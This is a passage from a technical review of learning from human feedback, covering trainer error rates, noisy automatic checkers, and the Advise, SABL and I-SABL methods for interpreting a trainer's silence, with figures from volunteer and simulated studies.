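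All these results come from a trainer whose errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, as Advise assumes. They are good evidence that the method works when those assumptions hold, but finding out whether people make mistakes this way requires experiments with human trainers.

### Where an error rate comes from

Loftin and colleagues measured how often people press the wrong button. In their online studies, an object approached from one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and a virtual dog or other figure had to run to the side the object was coming from. The right action was obvious, so the researchers could check every label. The average error rate was about 0.085 in two studies with volunteers and 0.034 in the first of their studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These rates correspond to a consistency of about 0.92 and 0.97.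 One label changes the odds that an action is good by a factor of 11 at the lower consistency and 28 at the higher.

One participant reported repeatedly mixing up the buttons at first, and another reported trouble with timing. Practice or a clearer layout would probably reduce such errors. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Loftin and colleagues excluded more data from the Mechanical Turk studies to remove people who did the bare minimum for their pay. This may have lowered the second rate. Both rates also exclude cases where the trainer pressed nothing, since nobody can tell whether the trainer had misjudged the action.

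These rates are best treated as a lower limit for harder tasks, because they mostly capture slips, and trainers in the studies had little chance to misjudge an action. In the dog-and-rat task, a trainer who bases feedback only on catches and misses makes errors far more often at some points than at others, so no single value of ε fits them. A designer could measure the error rate on practice examples with known answers, but these tend to be clear cases, where people make the fewest errors.

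The error rate also depends on the kind of feedback the trainer gives. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared ten people who judged an agent's last action with ten who suggested its next one. Those who made suggestions were more accurate, gave more advice per attempt and kept helping for longer. With so few participants, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to apply an error rate measured for one kind of feedback to another.

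### Consistency matters more than frequency

A designer who can improve only one of the two numbers should usually choose C. Under Advise's assumptions, the average evidence per action, measured as the change in the logarithm of the odds, is

L × (2C − 1) × ln(C / (1 − C))

A trainer who labels one action in ten with 95% accuracy supplies 0.265 units of evidence per action, about thirteen times the 0.020 supplied by a trainer who labels every action with 55% accuracy. In the experiments with Advise, rare but perfect labels also helped more than constant labels at C = 0.55 in both games.

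In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion with a simulated table-cleaning robot. The robot had to pick up a sponge, wipe both sides of the table and move a cup out of the way, and some wrong moves ended the attempt. The trainer was another program that had already learned the task. Its feedback was a suggestion for the robot's next action, not a judgement of a past one.

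When the trainer gave advice a quarter of the time, the robot did little better with a consistency of 0.75 or 0.8 than it did learning alone. At 0.95, it did almost as well as with perfect advice. More frequent advice barely helped, and at a consistency of 0.75 it slightly reduced the reward. Perfect advice was valuable even when the robot followed only a quarter of it.

Mistakes did more harm here than with Advise, which still gained from a consistency of 0.8. This is probably because Cruz and colleagues' robot carried out the suggestions it accepted, so a wrong one did immediate damage. Advise adds up many labels before settling on an action, so errors can cancel out. The figures of 0.8 and 0.95 are therefore specific to this robot and its task rather than general requirements for trainers.

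### Which mistakes average out

Advise gives both kinds of mistake the same probability, but a generous trainer will praise bad actions more often than they criticize good ones. Let α be the probability that the trainer praises a bad action and β the probability that they criticize a good one. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, the average label is

- 1 − β for a good action
- α for a bad action

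The expected label values of the good and bad actions differ by 1 − α − β. As labels accumulate, each action's average settles near its expected value, so the good action ends up with the higher average whenever α + β is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is above 1, the bad action ends up with the higher average. In Advise, both error rates equal 1 − C, so the condition reduces to C > 0.5.

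Heavy noise can therefore be harmless in the long run. A trainer who praises 60% of bad actions and criticizes 20% of good ones still ranks them correctly, because good actions are praised 80% of the time and bad ones 60%. But learning takes longer, because the number of labels needed to see this gap clearly grows roughly with 1 / (1 − α − β)². A gap of 0.1 takes about 36 times as many labels as a gap of 0.6.

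This guarantee concerns the average label, but Advise uses Δ, the difference between the counts of "rights" and "wrongs". For a trainer with a constant C above 0.5, the distinction doesn't matter much, because bad actions collect more "wrongs" than "rights" and their Δ tends to fall with every label. It does matter for the dog's trainer, whose labels follow catches and misses. At point 4, where the dog catches the rat 55% of the time, Δ rises by an average of 0.10 per visit, and at point 3 it rises by 0.42. A dog that visits point 4 five times as often as point 3 will probably build up a larger Δ there, and Advise will prefer the wrong point. A lucky start can cause this imbalance. There is a 17% chance that the dog's first three visits to point 4 all end in a catch, and if the dog had not yet tried the other points, a program that assumes C = 0.8 would then give point 4 a probability of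 93%. Comparing the proportion of praise at each point, instead of Δ, removes this dependence on the number of visits.

Averaging fails when error rates differ between actions so much that the trainer praises a worse action more often than the best one. Suppose a trainer praises the best action 60% of the time and a rival 65% of the time, perhaps because the rival looks impressive or because the trainer wants to encourage a near miss. With 100 labels for each action, the rival receives more praise with a probability of about 75%. More feedback makes this error more likely, and with 1,000 labels for each action the probability rises to 99%.

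This problem may not show up in an overall error rate. If the dog has four other choices and the trainer praises each of them 10% of the time, the average rate of praise for the five suboptimal actions is 21%. The trainer criticizes the best action 40% of the time, so α + β is 0.61, well below 1. But α + β must be below 1 for the best action paired with each other action separately, which means the trainer must praise the best action more often than any other. Differences between states matter less. A trainer who is careless in one state and careful in another still ranks the actions correctly in both, as long as α + β stays below 1 in each. However, a program with a single value of C will be too confident in the first state and not confident enough in the second.

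Researchers who train language models have found the same threshold. Their feedback often comes from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, which sometimes marks right answers wrong or wrong answers right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived that training succeeds when these two error rates add up to less than 1, drifts when they add up to exactly 1, and makes the model worse when they add up to more. They then trained a model that could solve about 13% of a set of programming problems.

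| Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Sum of the rates | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 18.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.1 | 0.16% |

In their theory, noise below the threshold slows learning but doesn't change the final result. The experiment fits this theory but was too short to confirm it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. They also describe a model that collapsed when 30% of the marks were reversed, although the error rates summed to only 0.6.

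If a designer knows the two rates, a simple formula can correct the average. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, measured their checker's error rates on a separate set of tasks and replaced each mark m, which is 0 or 1, with

(m − α) / (1 − α − β)

The corrected marks average 1 for good results and 0 for bad ones. Agents trained on them completed 5.1 percentage points more tasks than agents trained on the raw marks. But when every action has the same pair of error rates, the formula only shifts and rescales the marks. It cannot change the order of two actions, so the rival action with 65% praise would still rank higher.

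Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on the answer. They trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. Within about 50 training steps, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving well short of the accuracy they reached with a correct checker. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up even less accurate.

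## Learning from silence by inferring the trainer's strategy

Advise and COACH both learn nothing when the trainer stays silent, which loses a lot of information with some trainers. Silence means the action was wrong if the trainer praises correct actions and never scolds, and right if the trainer only scolds. An agent can learn from silence if it knows which kind of trainer it has, and it can infer this from enough feedback.

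### Four training strategies

Loftin and colleagues sort trainers by how often they respond to correct actions and how often they respond to incorrect ones. In the table below, "usually" means more than half the time.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Volunteer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praises | Usually scolds | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually praises | Usually silent | 125 |
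| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually scolds | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 |

The last column covers 227 training sessions from two online studies with volunteers. The task was the one Loftin and colleagues used to measure error rates, in which a virtual dog runs up, down, left or right towards a rat at one of 12 points. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) labels these session counts as participants, but only 105 people completed a session, and many of them trained more than one dog.

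In 56% of the sessions, the trainer usually stayed silent after a wrong action. An agent that ignores silence would have missed most of the information these trainers gave about its mistakes.

The figure is probably too high for the general public. The volunteers in *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, came from a university class in game design, a computer science mailing list, a Japanese dog forum and a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training. Dog trainers often avoid punishment because it tends to have more unwanted side effects than reward. In the first study, volunteers with more experience training dogs were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy, a statistically significant relationship. In the second study, all but four participants had trained dogs, and participants started with a reward-focused strategy in 62 of 83 sessions, compared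 with 64 of 144 in the first.

Among paid workers on Mechanical Turk, by contrast, 86% of the trainers in 519 sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. These workers earned a bonus if the dog learned well, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. The figures also leave out sessions in which the dog learned fewer than half of the correct responses. Some dogs ran a program that ignored silence, so this exclusion may have removed reward-focused trainers more often than balanced ones.

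Loftin and colleagues expected people to be less willing to punish a dog than a machine, so they varied the learner's appearance on Mechanical Turk. The share of balanced sessions was 85% for a dog, 88% for a robot, 84% for a snake and 83% for a plain arrow. They compared the dog with the robot and the snake with the arrow, and neither difference was significant. In a later set of studies, some of the dogs cried out when punished. Of the sessions with these dogs, 24% were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but this difference was not significant either. Experience with dogs is the only influence on strategy that these studies support well.

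### A model with two rates of silence

The feedback model has three parameters. The error rate ε is the probability that the trainer misjudges an action. The other two describe the trainer's strategy:

- μ+ is the probability that the trainer stays silent after judging an action correct
- μ− is the probability that the trainer stays silent after judging an action incorrect

A reward-focused trainer has a low μ+ and a high μ−, and a punishment-focused trainer has the reverse. The three parameters give the probability of every response.

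| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− |
| Incorrect action | ε(1 − μ+) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

The probability of silence has two terms because silence can arise in two ways. After a correct action, the trainer may have judged it correct and withheld praise, or mistakenly judged it incorrect and withheld a scolding.

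Take a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9:

| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Incorrect action | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Praise is nine times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, and the reverse is true of scolding. Both ratios equal (1 − ε) / ε because the μ terms cancel. A trainer's strategy therefore affects how often they press each button, but not how much the agent should conclude from a press.

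The strategy does determine what silence means. The probability of silence after a correct action, divided by its probability after an incorrect one, is

((1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−) / (εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−)

For this trainer the ratio is 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22, so silence is evidence against the action. The ratio is above 1 whenever μ+ exceeds μ−. If a trainer praises every action they judge correct and never scolds, the ratio is ε / (1 − ε), and silence counts against an action exactly as much as negative feedback would.

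When μ+ and μ− are equal, the ratio is 1 and silence carries no information. The model then gives the same results as the version of Advise that assumes one best action per state, with C = 1 − ε. But a balanced trainer can have unequal rates. Someone who misses 40% of the chances to praise and only 5% of the chances to scold still counts as balanced. With ε = 0.1, their silence is 4.3 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one.

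### Updating beliefs with SABL

SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) applies Bayes' rule to this model. For each state, it stores the probability that each action is the preferred one, starting with all actions equally likely. The agent takes the most probable action and waits for a response. If the trainer presses more than one button, SABL counts only the last press, so the trainer can correct a mistake. It then updates the probabilities as in the earlier six-point dog task.

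Suppose a rat appears at the top of the screen for the first time and the dog runs left. Each of the four directions has a probability of 0.25. If the reward-focused trainer in the example stays silent, the calculation is

- left: 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045
- up, down and right: 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.205 each

These add up to 0.66. After rescaling, left has a probability of 0.045 / 0.66, or about 0.07, and each of the others has 0.31. Positive feedback would have raised the probability of left to 0.75. Negative feedback would have lowered it to 0.04, so silence from this trainer is nearly as strong evidence against left as negative feedback.

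The dog can learn even without a press from the trainer. If it tries left, down and right in turn and the trainer gives no feedback after any of them, the probability of up rises to 0.60.

SABL needs all three parameters in advance, and assuming the wrong trainer strategy can be worse than assuming none. The next table shows the probability that left is correct after one response, under three assumptions about the trainer, all with ε = 0.1.

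| Assumed strategy | μ+ | μ− | After praise | After scolding | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

If the trainer is reward-focused but the program assumes a punishment-focused one, the trainer usually stays silent after the dog's first wrong turn, and the program treats the silence as approval. The dog repeats the turn next time, and another silence raises the program's estimate that the turn is correct. The trainer would have to scold the dog to break the pattern, and a reward-focused trainer rarely does.

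### Inferring the strategy with I-SABL

A designer rarely knows a new trainer's strategy, so I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates it during training. This is difficult because the agent must infer the strategy from how the trainer responds to correct actions, but it needs the strategy to work out which actions are correct.

I-SABL deals with this by expectation maximization (EM), a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and choosing the best answer given those estimates. Here the hidden quantities are μ+ and μ−, and the answer is the trainer's preferred action in each state. Before training, the program treats every combination of μ+ and μ− between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each new response it does the following:

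1. It starts from a random guess at the preferred action in every state.
2. Assuming that guess is right, it calculates how well each combination of μ+ and μ− explains all the responses so far, and gives more weight to combinations that explain them better.
3. Using those weights, it chooses a new preferred action for each state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the choices stop changing.

The third step comes down to a simple score. For an action a in state s, let p, n and z be the number of times the trainer has responded with positive feedback, negative feedback and silence. The new choice is

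λ(s) = argmaxₐ [α(pₐ − nₐ) + βzₐ]

The weights α and β set how much a button press and a silence count. They are unrelated to the two error rates also called α and β in the discussion of which mistakes average out. α is always positive if the trainer is right more often than wrong. β is positive if the responses so far suggest that silence means "yes", negative if they suggest "no", and close to zero if they suggest neither.

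Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice:

β / α = average of ln[((1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−) / (εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−)] / ln[(1 − ε) / ε]

The average runs over all combinations of μ+ and μ−, weighted as in step 2. The ratio ranges from −1, where silence counts as much as a scolding, to 1, where it counts as much as praise. For a trainer known to have μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, with ε = 0.1, the ratio is −0.69.

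A small example shows how the program reaches such a value. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only the three strategies in the last table are possible. The rat has appeared at the top three times. The dog ran up twice and got praise both times, then ran left once and got silence. If the program's current guess is that up is correct, the probability of these responses is

- balanced: 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.066
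- reward-focused: 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.82 = 0.538
- punishment-focused: 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.18 = 0.001

After only three responses, the reward-focused strategy has 89% of the weight, and β / α is −0.61. The program can now use what it learned at the top of the screen everywhere else. When a rat appears at a new point and the trainer stays silent after the dog's first move there, that move scores below the three untried ones, so the dog tries a different move next time.

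I-SABL needs some button presses to get started. If the only evidence is a single silence, two explanations fit equally well: the action was correct and the trainer tends to withhold praise, or it was incorrect and the trainer tends to withhold punishment. EM will keep whichever explanation its random starting guess favoured. More generally, EM guarantees only an answer that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best one overall.

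### Tests with volunteers

The two volunteer studies also compared learning programs. In the first, SABL was tested against two programs that scored praise as 1 and scolding as −1, and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does. The other counted silence as 0, as an earlier chat-room agent called COBOT did, so an action's average moved back towards zero if the trainer stopped responding to it.

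SABL learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% for the program that ignored silence and 19% for the one that scored it as 0. It also took significantly fewer steps to do so. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog.

SABL's advantage here must come from how it handled the presses, because it learned nothing from silence either. It assumed a balanced trainer, with μ+ and μ− both at 0.1. One difference is that SABL counted only the last press after each action, while the other programs added all the presses together. If a volunteer pressed "bad" by mistake and then "good", SABL recorded "good" and the others recorded zero.

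The second study isolates the value of silence better, because I-SABL and SABL treat button presses the same way. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of its sessions and SABL in 23%. Both took about the same time to learn half of the responses, and then three quarters, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This is the expected pattern if I-SABL first has to learn what silence means.

SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute its slower learning in the second study to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, who gave less explicit feedback. The gain from I-SABL is therefore likely to be smaller with people like the Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom responded to nearly everything. Only 26 people in the second study finished training a dog, and 18 of them trained two or more.

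Neither study shows how I-SABL compares with a good numeric method. The second study did not include the numeric programs, and Loftin and colleagues did not test one that scored silence as slightly negative, which would be a simple and obvious alternative for a reward-focused trainer. He, Chen and An later used I-SABL as a baseline for their own method.

### Simulated trainers and the cost of a wrong assumption

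Simulations allow a cleaner test because the researchers can set the trainer's strategy. Loftin and colleagues first used tasks with 2 to 20 states and 2 to 4 actions, and a simulated trainer with an error rate of 0.2. I-SABL's advantage over a version of SABL that assumed a balanced trainer grew as the gap between μ+ and μ− widened. When the trainer really was balanced, I-SABL did about as well as SABL.

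The second simulation was a task in which each action affects what happens next. The agent moved around a 15 by 15 grid. The trainer wanted it to reach one of 48 possible goals and to avoid one kind of obstacle, another kind, both or neither, which makes 192 possible policies. With so few policies, I-SABL did not need EM. It paired each policy with each of three trainer strategies and updated the probabilities of all 576 combinations directly by Bayes' rule. The error rate was 0.05.

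The table gives the average number of steps before the program ranked the correct policy first. "Failed" means the program did not find the correct policy in most runs.

| Trainer's real strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

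The averages are uncertain by 9 to 28 steps in either direction, so the small differences between I-SABL and a correctly informed SABL may be due to chance, but the large differences are not. An agent that assumed a balanced trainer when the real one was reward-focused or punishment-focused took two to four times as many steps as one that knew the strategy, but it still learned. An agent that assumed the opposite strategy usually failed to learn at all. A designer who cannot infer the strategy should therefore set μ+ equal to μ−, even though the agent then learns nothing from silence.

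I-SABL needed an average of 15 button presses from a punishment-focused trainer, compared with 39 from a balanced trainer and 54 from a reward-focused one. A trainer who responds only to mistakes has less to do as the agent improves. Volunteers chose this strategy in only 6 of 227 sessions, even though it would save them considerable effort.

These are best-case results for I-SABL. The simulated trainer followed the feedback model exactly and used one of the three strategies I-SABL could infer, and I-SABL was given the true error rate, ε. I-SABL does not estimate ε, so with a real trainer the designer has to supply it.

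### Trainers who change strategy

I-SABL also assumes that the trainer keeps the same strategy throughout. To check this, Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session in half and classified the trainer's strategy in each half. The two halves had the same strategy in 85% of sessions in the first study and 92% in the second.

The most common change in strategy in the first study was from reward-focused to balanced. It happened in 10 sessions, 7% of the total and 16% of those that began as reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues report that this change often coincided with better performance by the dog. They suggest that once the dog had mostly learned the task, trainers began to punish the remaining mistakes to preserve what it had learned. One volunteer described doing this, and explained that mistakes were acceptable at first because the dog was new to the task.

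Classifying a trainer's strategy separately in each half of a session can miss changes in what silence means. Another volunteer ignored mistakes throughout, but praised every correct response at first and later only some of them, chosen at random. If this person still praised more than half of the correct responses, the strategy would count as reward-focused in both halves, even though silence would have changed from a fairly clear "no" to something much closer to neutral.

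Such changes are probably not limited to dog trainers. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people adapt their teaching to whether a robot makes errors, both when they must choose from fixed responses and when they can teach freely. MacGlashan and colleagues note that several earlier studies found that trainers gave less feedback as training went on. The trainers may have been responding to the agent's progress or getting tired.

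SABL with a fixed reward-focused setting can unlearn a correct action when the trainer falls silent because the dog has succeeded. Suppose the trainer praises the dog five times for running up and then stops responding. With the parameters used above, each praise multiplies the odds of up against any other direction by 9, and each silence divides them by about 4.6. After eight silences the dog abandons the correct action. I-SABL is less vulnerable because it re-estimates μ+ as the silences accumulate. However, it gives the first response of the session as much weight as the latest, so it will be slow to detect the change. Loftin and colleagues say the model could be extended to cover changes in strategy, but they did not build or test such an extension.

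### Other limits of the model

I-SABL uses the same pair of silence rates for every state, but a person may well respond differently to different parts of a task, for example by praising only the difficult steps.

A recent method for training language models addresses this problem in a different setting. When people use a chatbot, they may copy an answer they like, but they seldom do anything to mark an answer they dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train one model to estimate the probability y that the user liked an answer, and another to estimate the probability t that the user would act on it. If the user does nothing, the probability that they liked the answer is

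y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

If an answer has a 50% chance of being liked and the user does nothing, that probability falls to 9% for a factual answer that satisfied users copy 90% of the time. It falls only to 47% for an answer in a casual conversation, where satisfied users copy 10% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of rated answers by hiding some of the ratings to simulate silence. On a collection about safety, its estimates explained 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 55% for a model that treated every silence as dislike. The gain with real users could be smaller because copying data measure only how often people both like an answer and act on it, so a popular answer that people rarely copy can look the same as an unpopular one. The method also assumes that nobody copies an answer by mistake, whereas SABL allows for errors through ε.

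SABL and I-SABL assume, too, that each state has one correct action and that all the others are equally wrong. In the six-point dog task, a trainer who prefers point 3 would have to be as likely to praise point 6 as point 4. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, relaxed this assumption in a variant called Advantage-SABL. It makes the probability of praise rise smoothly with δ, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the average value of all the actions in that state:

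P(positive feedback) = (1 − μ+) × [(1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−kδ)) + ε]

The constant k sets how sharply the trainer distinguishes good actions from bad. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, a trainer who never withholds praise would praise point 3 on 87% of visits, point 4 on 75% and point 6 on 13%.

The variant loses one of I-SABL's strengths because the designer has to set μ+ and μ− by hand. Its effect on learning is also unknown, since Loftin and colleagues used it inside a larger system that learned from both demonstrations and feedback, and did not compare it with the original model. Learning from feedback alone was very inefficient in their tasks.

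The model also handles late feedback poorly, because it credits each press to the latest action. In the volunteer studies a new rat appeared every two seconds, so a late "good" for one action could count as praise for the next. I-SABL makes this worse in one respect, because it also learns from the misleading silence after the first action. TAMER and COACH both allow for reaction time, and a designer could add a similar correction here.

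Finally, the model assumes that a silent trainer has judged the action and is withholding either praise for a correct action or punishment for an incorrect one. That was reasonable in the volunteer studies, where anyone could see whether the dog had run to the correct side. But the model cannot represent a trainer who stays silent because they can't tell whether the action was correct.

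## Telling approval from confusion when the trainer says nothing

I-SABL may misinterpret a trainer's silence when the trainer can't judge an action. If a program mistakes this confusion for approval, the agent will become most confident about the actions its trainer understood least. I-SABL may also misinterpret silence when the trainer is distracted or tired, has stopped responding because the agent seems to know the task, or finds an action good enough but not worth a button press.

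### Four reasons for silence

Each reason predicts a different pattern of silence, so a record of the session can help to tell them apart.

| Reason for silence | When silence should be common | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The action was acceptable | After sound but unremarkable actions, at any time | The trainer calls these actions good when asked later |
| The trainer could not judge the action | Where the options are close in value or luck decides the outcome | The trainer gives different answers about the same action on different occasions |
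| The trainer was distracted or tired | In long runs, whatever the agent does | The trainer is looking elsewhere or misses obvious mistakes |
| The agent seems trained | After many correct actions in a row | The trainer responds again as soon as the agent makes a mistake |

Timing alone can't always show why a trainer has gone silent, because tired trainers and satisfied trainers both go quiet late in a session. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite a finding from the chat-room agent COBOT that people stop praising an agent once it appears to have learned its task. A designer could check whether a silent trainer is satisfied by having the agent make an obvious but harmless mistake. A satisfied trainer would object, while one who had stopped watching would not.

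A program is less likely to misread an absent trainer's silence if it knows when the trainer is watching. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, gave their program this information in a task where a robot pushes a cup to a marked place on a table. While the trainer watches, the robot tries actions the trainer has not yet seen, as well as actions that have received more praise than blame. When the trainer is away, it keeps to the praised actions if there are any. If the trainer watches an action and stays silent, the program records the action as seen but not approved, and it ignores silence while the trainer is away.

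Their simulated trainer responded to 90% of actions when attentive and to none when inattentive. When the trainer was attentive for 20 of 100 rounds, the robot collected 44% more reward than one using ordinary policy shaping, the approach of Griffith and colleagues. In a test with ten people, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers set the periods of attention in advance, whereas a robot in a home would have to detect when its trainer was paying attention.

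Approval and confusion are harder to separate, because both can occur while the trainer is watching closely. The designer needs to know what the trainer thought of the actions that received no feedback. In a study by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, participants gave such opinions during breaks from training, using a survey that showed the table as 48 squares. They rated each possible action in each square as good, bad or neutral. Comparing these ratings with the button presses would show whether a silent trainer had an opinion. A few early participants mixed up the directions until the researchers reworded the survey.

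### Twenty-six people and a simulated trainer

Cederborg and colleagues tested whether people's feedback is as useful as a simulated trainer's, and whether instructions can change what people mean by silence. Their 26 volunteers first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised giving feedback on one video. They then judged two more five-minute videos, each on a different board. Pac-Man paused briefly after every action, and the open-ended instructions let volunteers press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action" without saying what silence meant. On average, the volunteers were silent 30% of the time.

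The volunteers then judged the same two videos again, this time with left and right reversed so that the games looked new. Before this second round, they received one of two sets of instructions:

- Thirteen people heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake. They were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action.
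- The other thirteen heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They were to press "correct" when it acted reasonably well, and "bad" only when they were sure it had made a serious mistake.

Everyone judged the same recorded actions, so differences in the feedback could not come from differences in what people saw. The simulated trainer, which had learned one policy that always won, judged these actions too. It praised actions that matched the policy and criticized those that did not, but stayed silent about actions it had not come across while learning the policy, so its silence always meant "don't know".

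Cederborg and colleagues gave each set of labels to an agent that also learned from the game's reward. The agent used Griffith and colleagues' formula for a single action, with C set to 0.7. It would have mastered both boards without any labels, so the researchers measured its average score over 1,000 games, which is higher when the agent learns sooner.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
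|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People with open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated trainer added 18 points on each board. People with open-ended instructions added 36 on one and 59 on the other, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected them to do worse than the simulated trainer.

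People did better because they recognized more than one way to win. Suppose Pac-Man can clear the board by going either left or right around a wall. A person can praise both routes, but a simulated trainer whose own policy goes left will criticize every move to the right. At C = 0.7, one label on each move makes the agent 2.3 times as likely to go left as right, even if the routes are equally good. The simulated trainer still helped because its labels were correct in the most dangerous situations, where only one move escapes the ghost. A simulated trainer that accepted every winning move might well have matched or beaten the volunteers.

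The published margins of error, between 1 and 7 points, are too narrow for conclusions about people in general, because they are calculated as if 30 learning runs from one person's labels were 30 independent results. Counting each person once widens the margin for the open-ended instructions to at most about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second. The volunteers' lead over the simulated trainer is still clear with these wider margins.

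The effect of the instructions is less certain. People told that silence means "good" scored 12 and 39 points below those told that it means "bad", but by the same cautious calculation these gaps could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a likely reason is that the first group had less need to praise good moves, so the agent received fewer useful labels.

### Why counting silence as praise helped

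Cederborg and colleagues next took the labels people gave under the open-ended instructions and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Counting each silence as a "good" label improved learning on both boards. They then reinterpreted silence in the same way for people who had been told what it would mean. Even when people had been told that silence meant "bad", counting it as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad". It seems that people naturally use silence to mean approval, and that the habit is too strong for instructions to change.

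But Cederborg and colleagues also found evidence for another explanation. When they ignored the volunteers and gave every action in the videos the same label, the agent learned significantly better from all "good" labels than from all "bad" ones. The researchers had made the videos by playing the game themselves, and although they sometimes lost, they played far better than an agent moving at random, which almost always dies. Any rule that adds praise to the recorded actions therefore pushes the agent towards competent play, whatever the volunteers meant.

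In a situation with four possible moves and no other information, the agent's formula gives each move a 25% chance. Suppose the video showed one of these moves and the volunteer said nothing. Counting the silence as "good" raises the chance of that move to 32%, and counting it as "bad" lowers it to 17%. The first rule makes the agent partly copy the player in the video, and the second makes it avoid what the player did.

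Treating silence as approval can work even when silence means nothing. Suppose 80% of the recorded moves were good, and people stayed silent after 30% of the good moves and 30% of the bad ones. Silence would then carry no information about a move, but a program that read it as "good" would be right 80% of the time. The learning scores can't distinguish this case from real approval, whereas comparing how often people stayed silent after good and bad moves would. Cederborg and colleagues call for experiments in tasks with a different balance of good and bad actions.

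Designers should therefore be careful about copying the rule in live training, where a new agent has no skilled player to imitate and most of its early actions may be poor. Counting silence as praise would then reinforce those poor actions. Cederborg and colleagues also suggest that the right interpretation may depend on the trainer. Some trainers may stay silent when an action is acceptable but perhaps not the best, and others when it is bad but not a serious mistake. For others, silence may mean nothing useful.

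### Silence that depends on difficulty

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on the recorded data. This holds when a trainer leaves for ten minutes to answer the phone, provided the program logs the absence. But when a confused trainer says nothing because the verdict is unclear, the chance of a gap depends on the missing judgement itself, so the data are not missing at random.

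An invented example shows the damage. An agent takes 100 actions, 80 in easy situations and 20 in hard ones.

| | Easy situations | Hard situations |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 80 | 20 |
| Trainer responds | 75 | 5 |
| Responses that are correct | 72 | 3 |
| Trainer stays silent | 5 | 15 |

If the program drops the silent steps, hard situations account for a fifth of the actions but only 5 of the 80 labels, so the agent gets little help where it probably needs the most. The remaining labels also make the trainer look too reliable. Of the 80, 75 are correct, so a designer who measured consistency from them would set C at 94%, and each label would change the odds by a factor of 15. In the hard situations, only 60% of labels are correct, which justifies a factor of 1.5.

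Assigning labels to the silences is no better. Suppose about half of the 15 actions that received no feedback in hard situations were mistakes. Labelling all 15 "good" or all 15 "bad" would then produce seven or eight false labels, more than the five real labels the trainer gave.

Repetition makes this worse if the same action confuses the trainer every time. At C = 0.7, counting five silences as "good" puts the odds at 69 to 1 in favour of an action the trainer never understood. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The same is probably true of a person who cannot judge an action at all.

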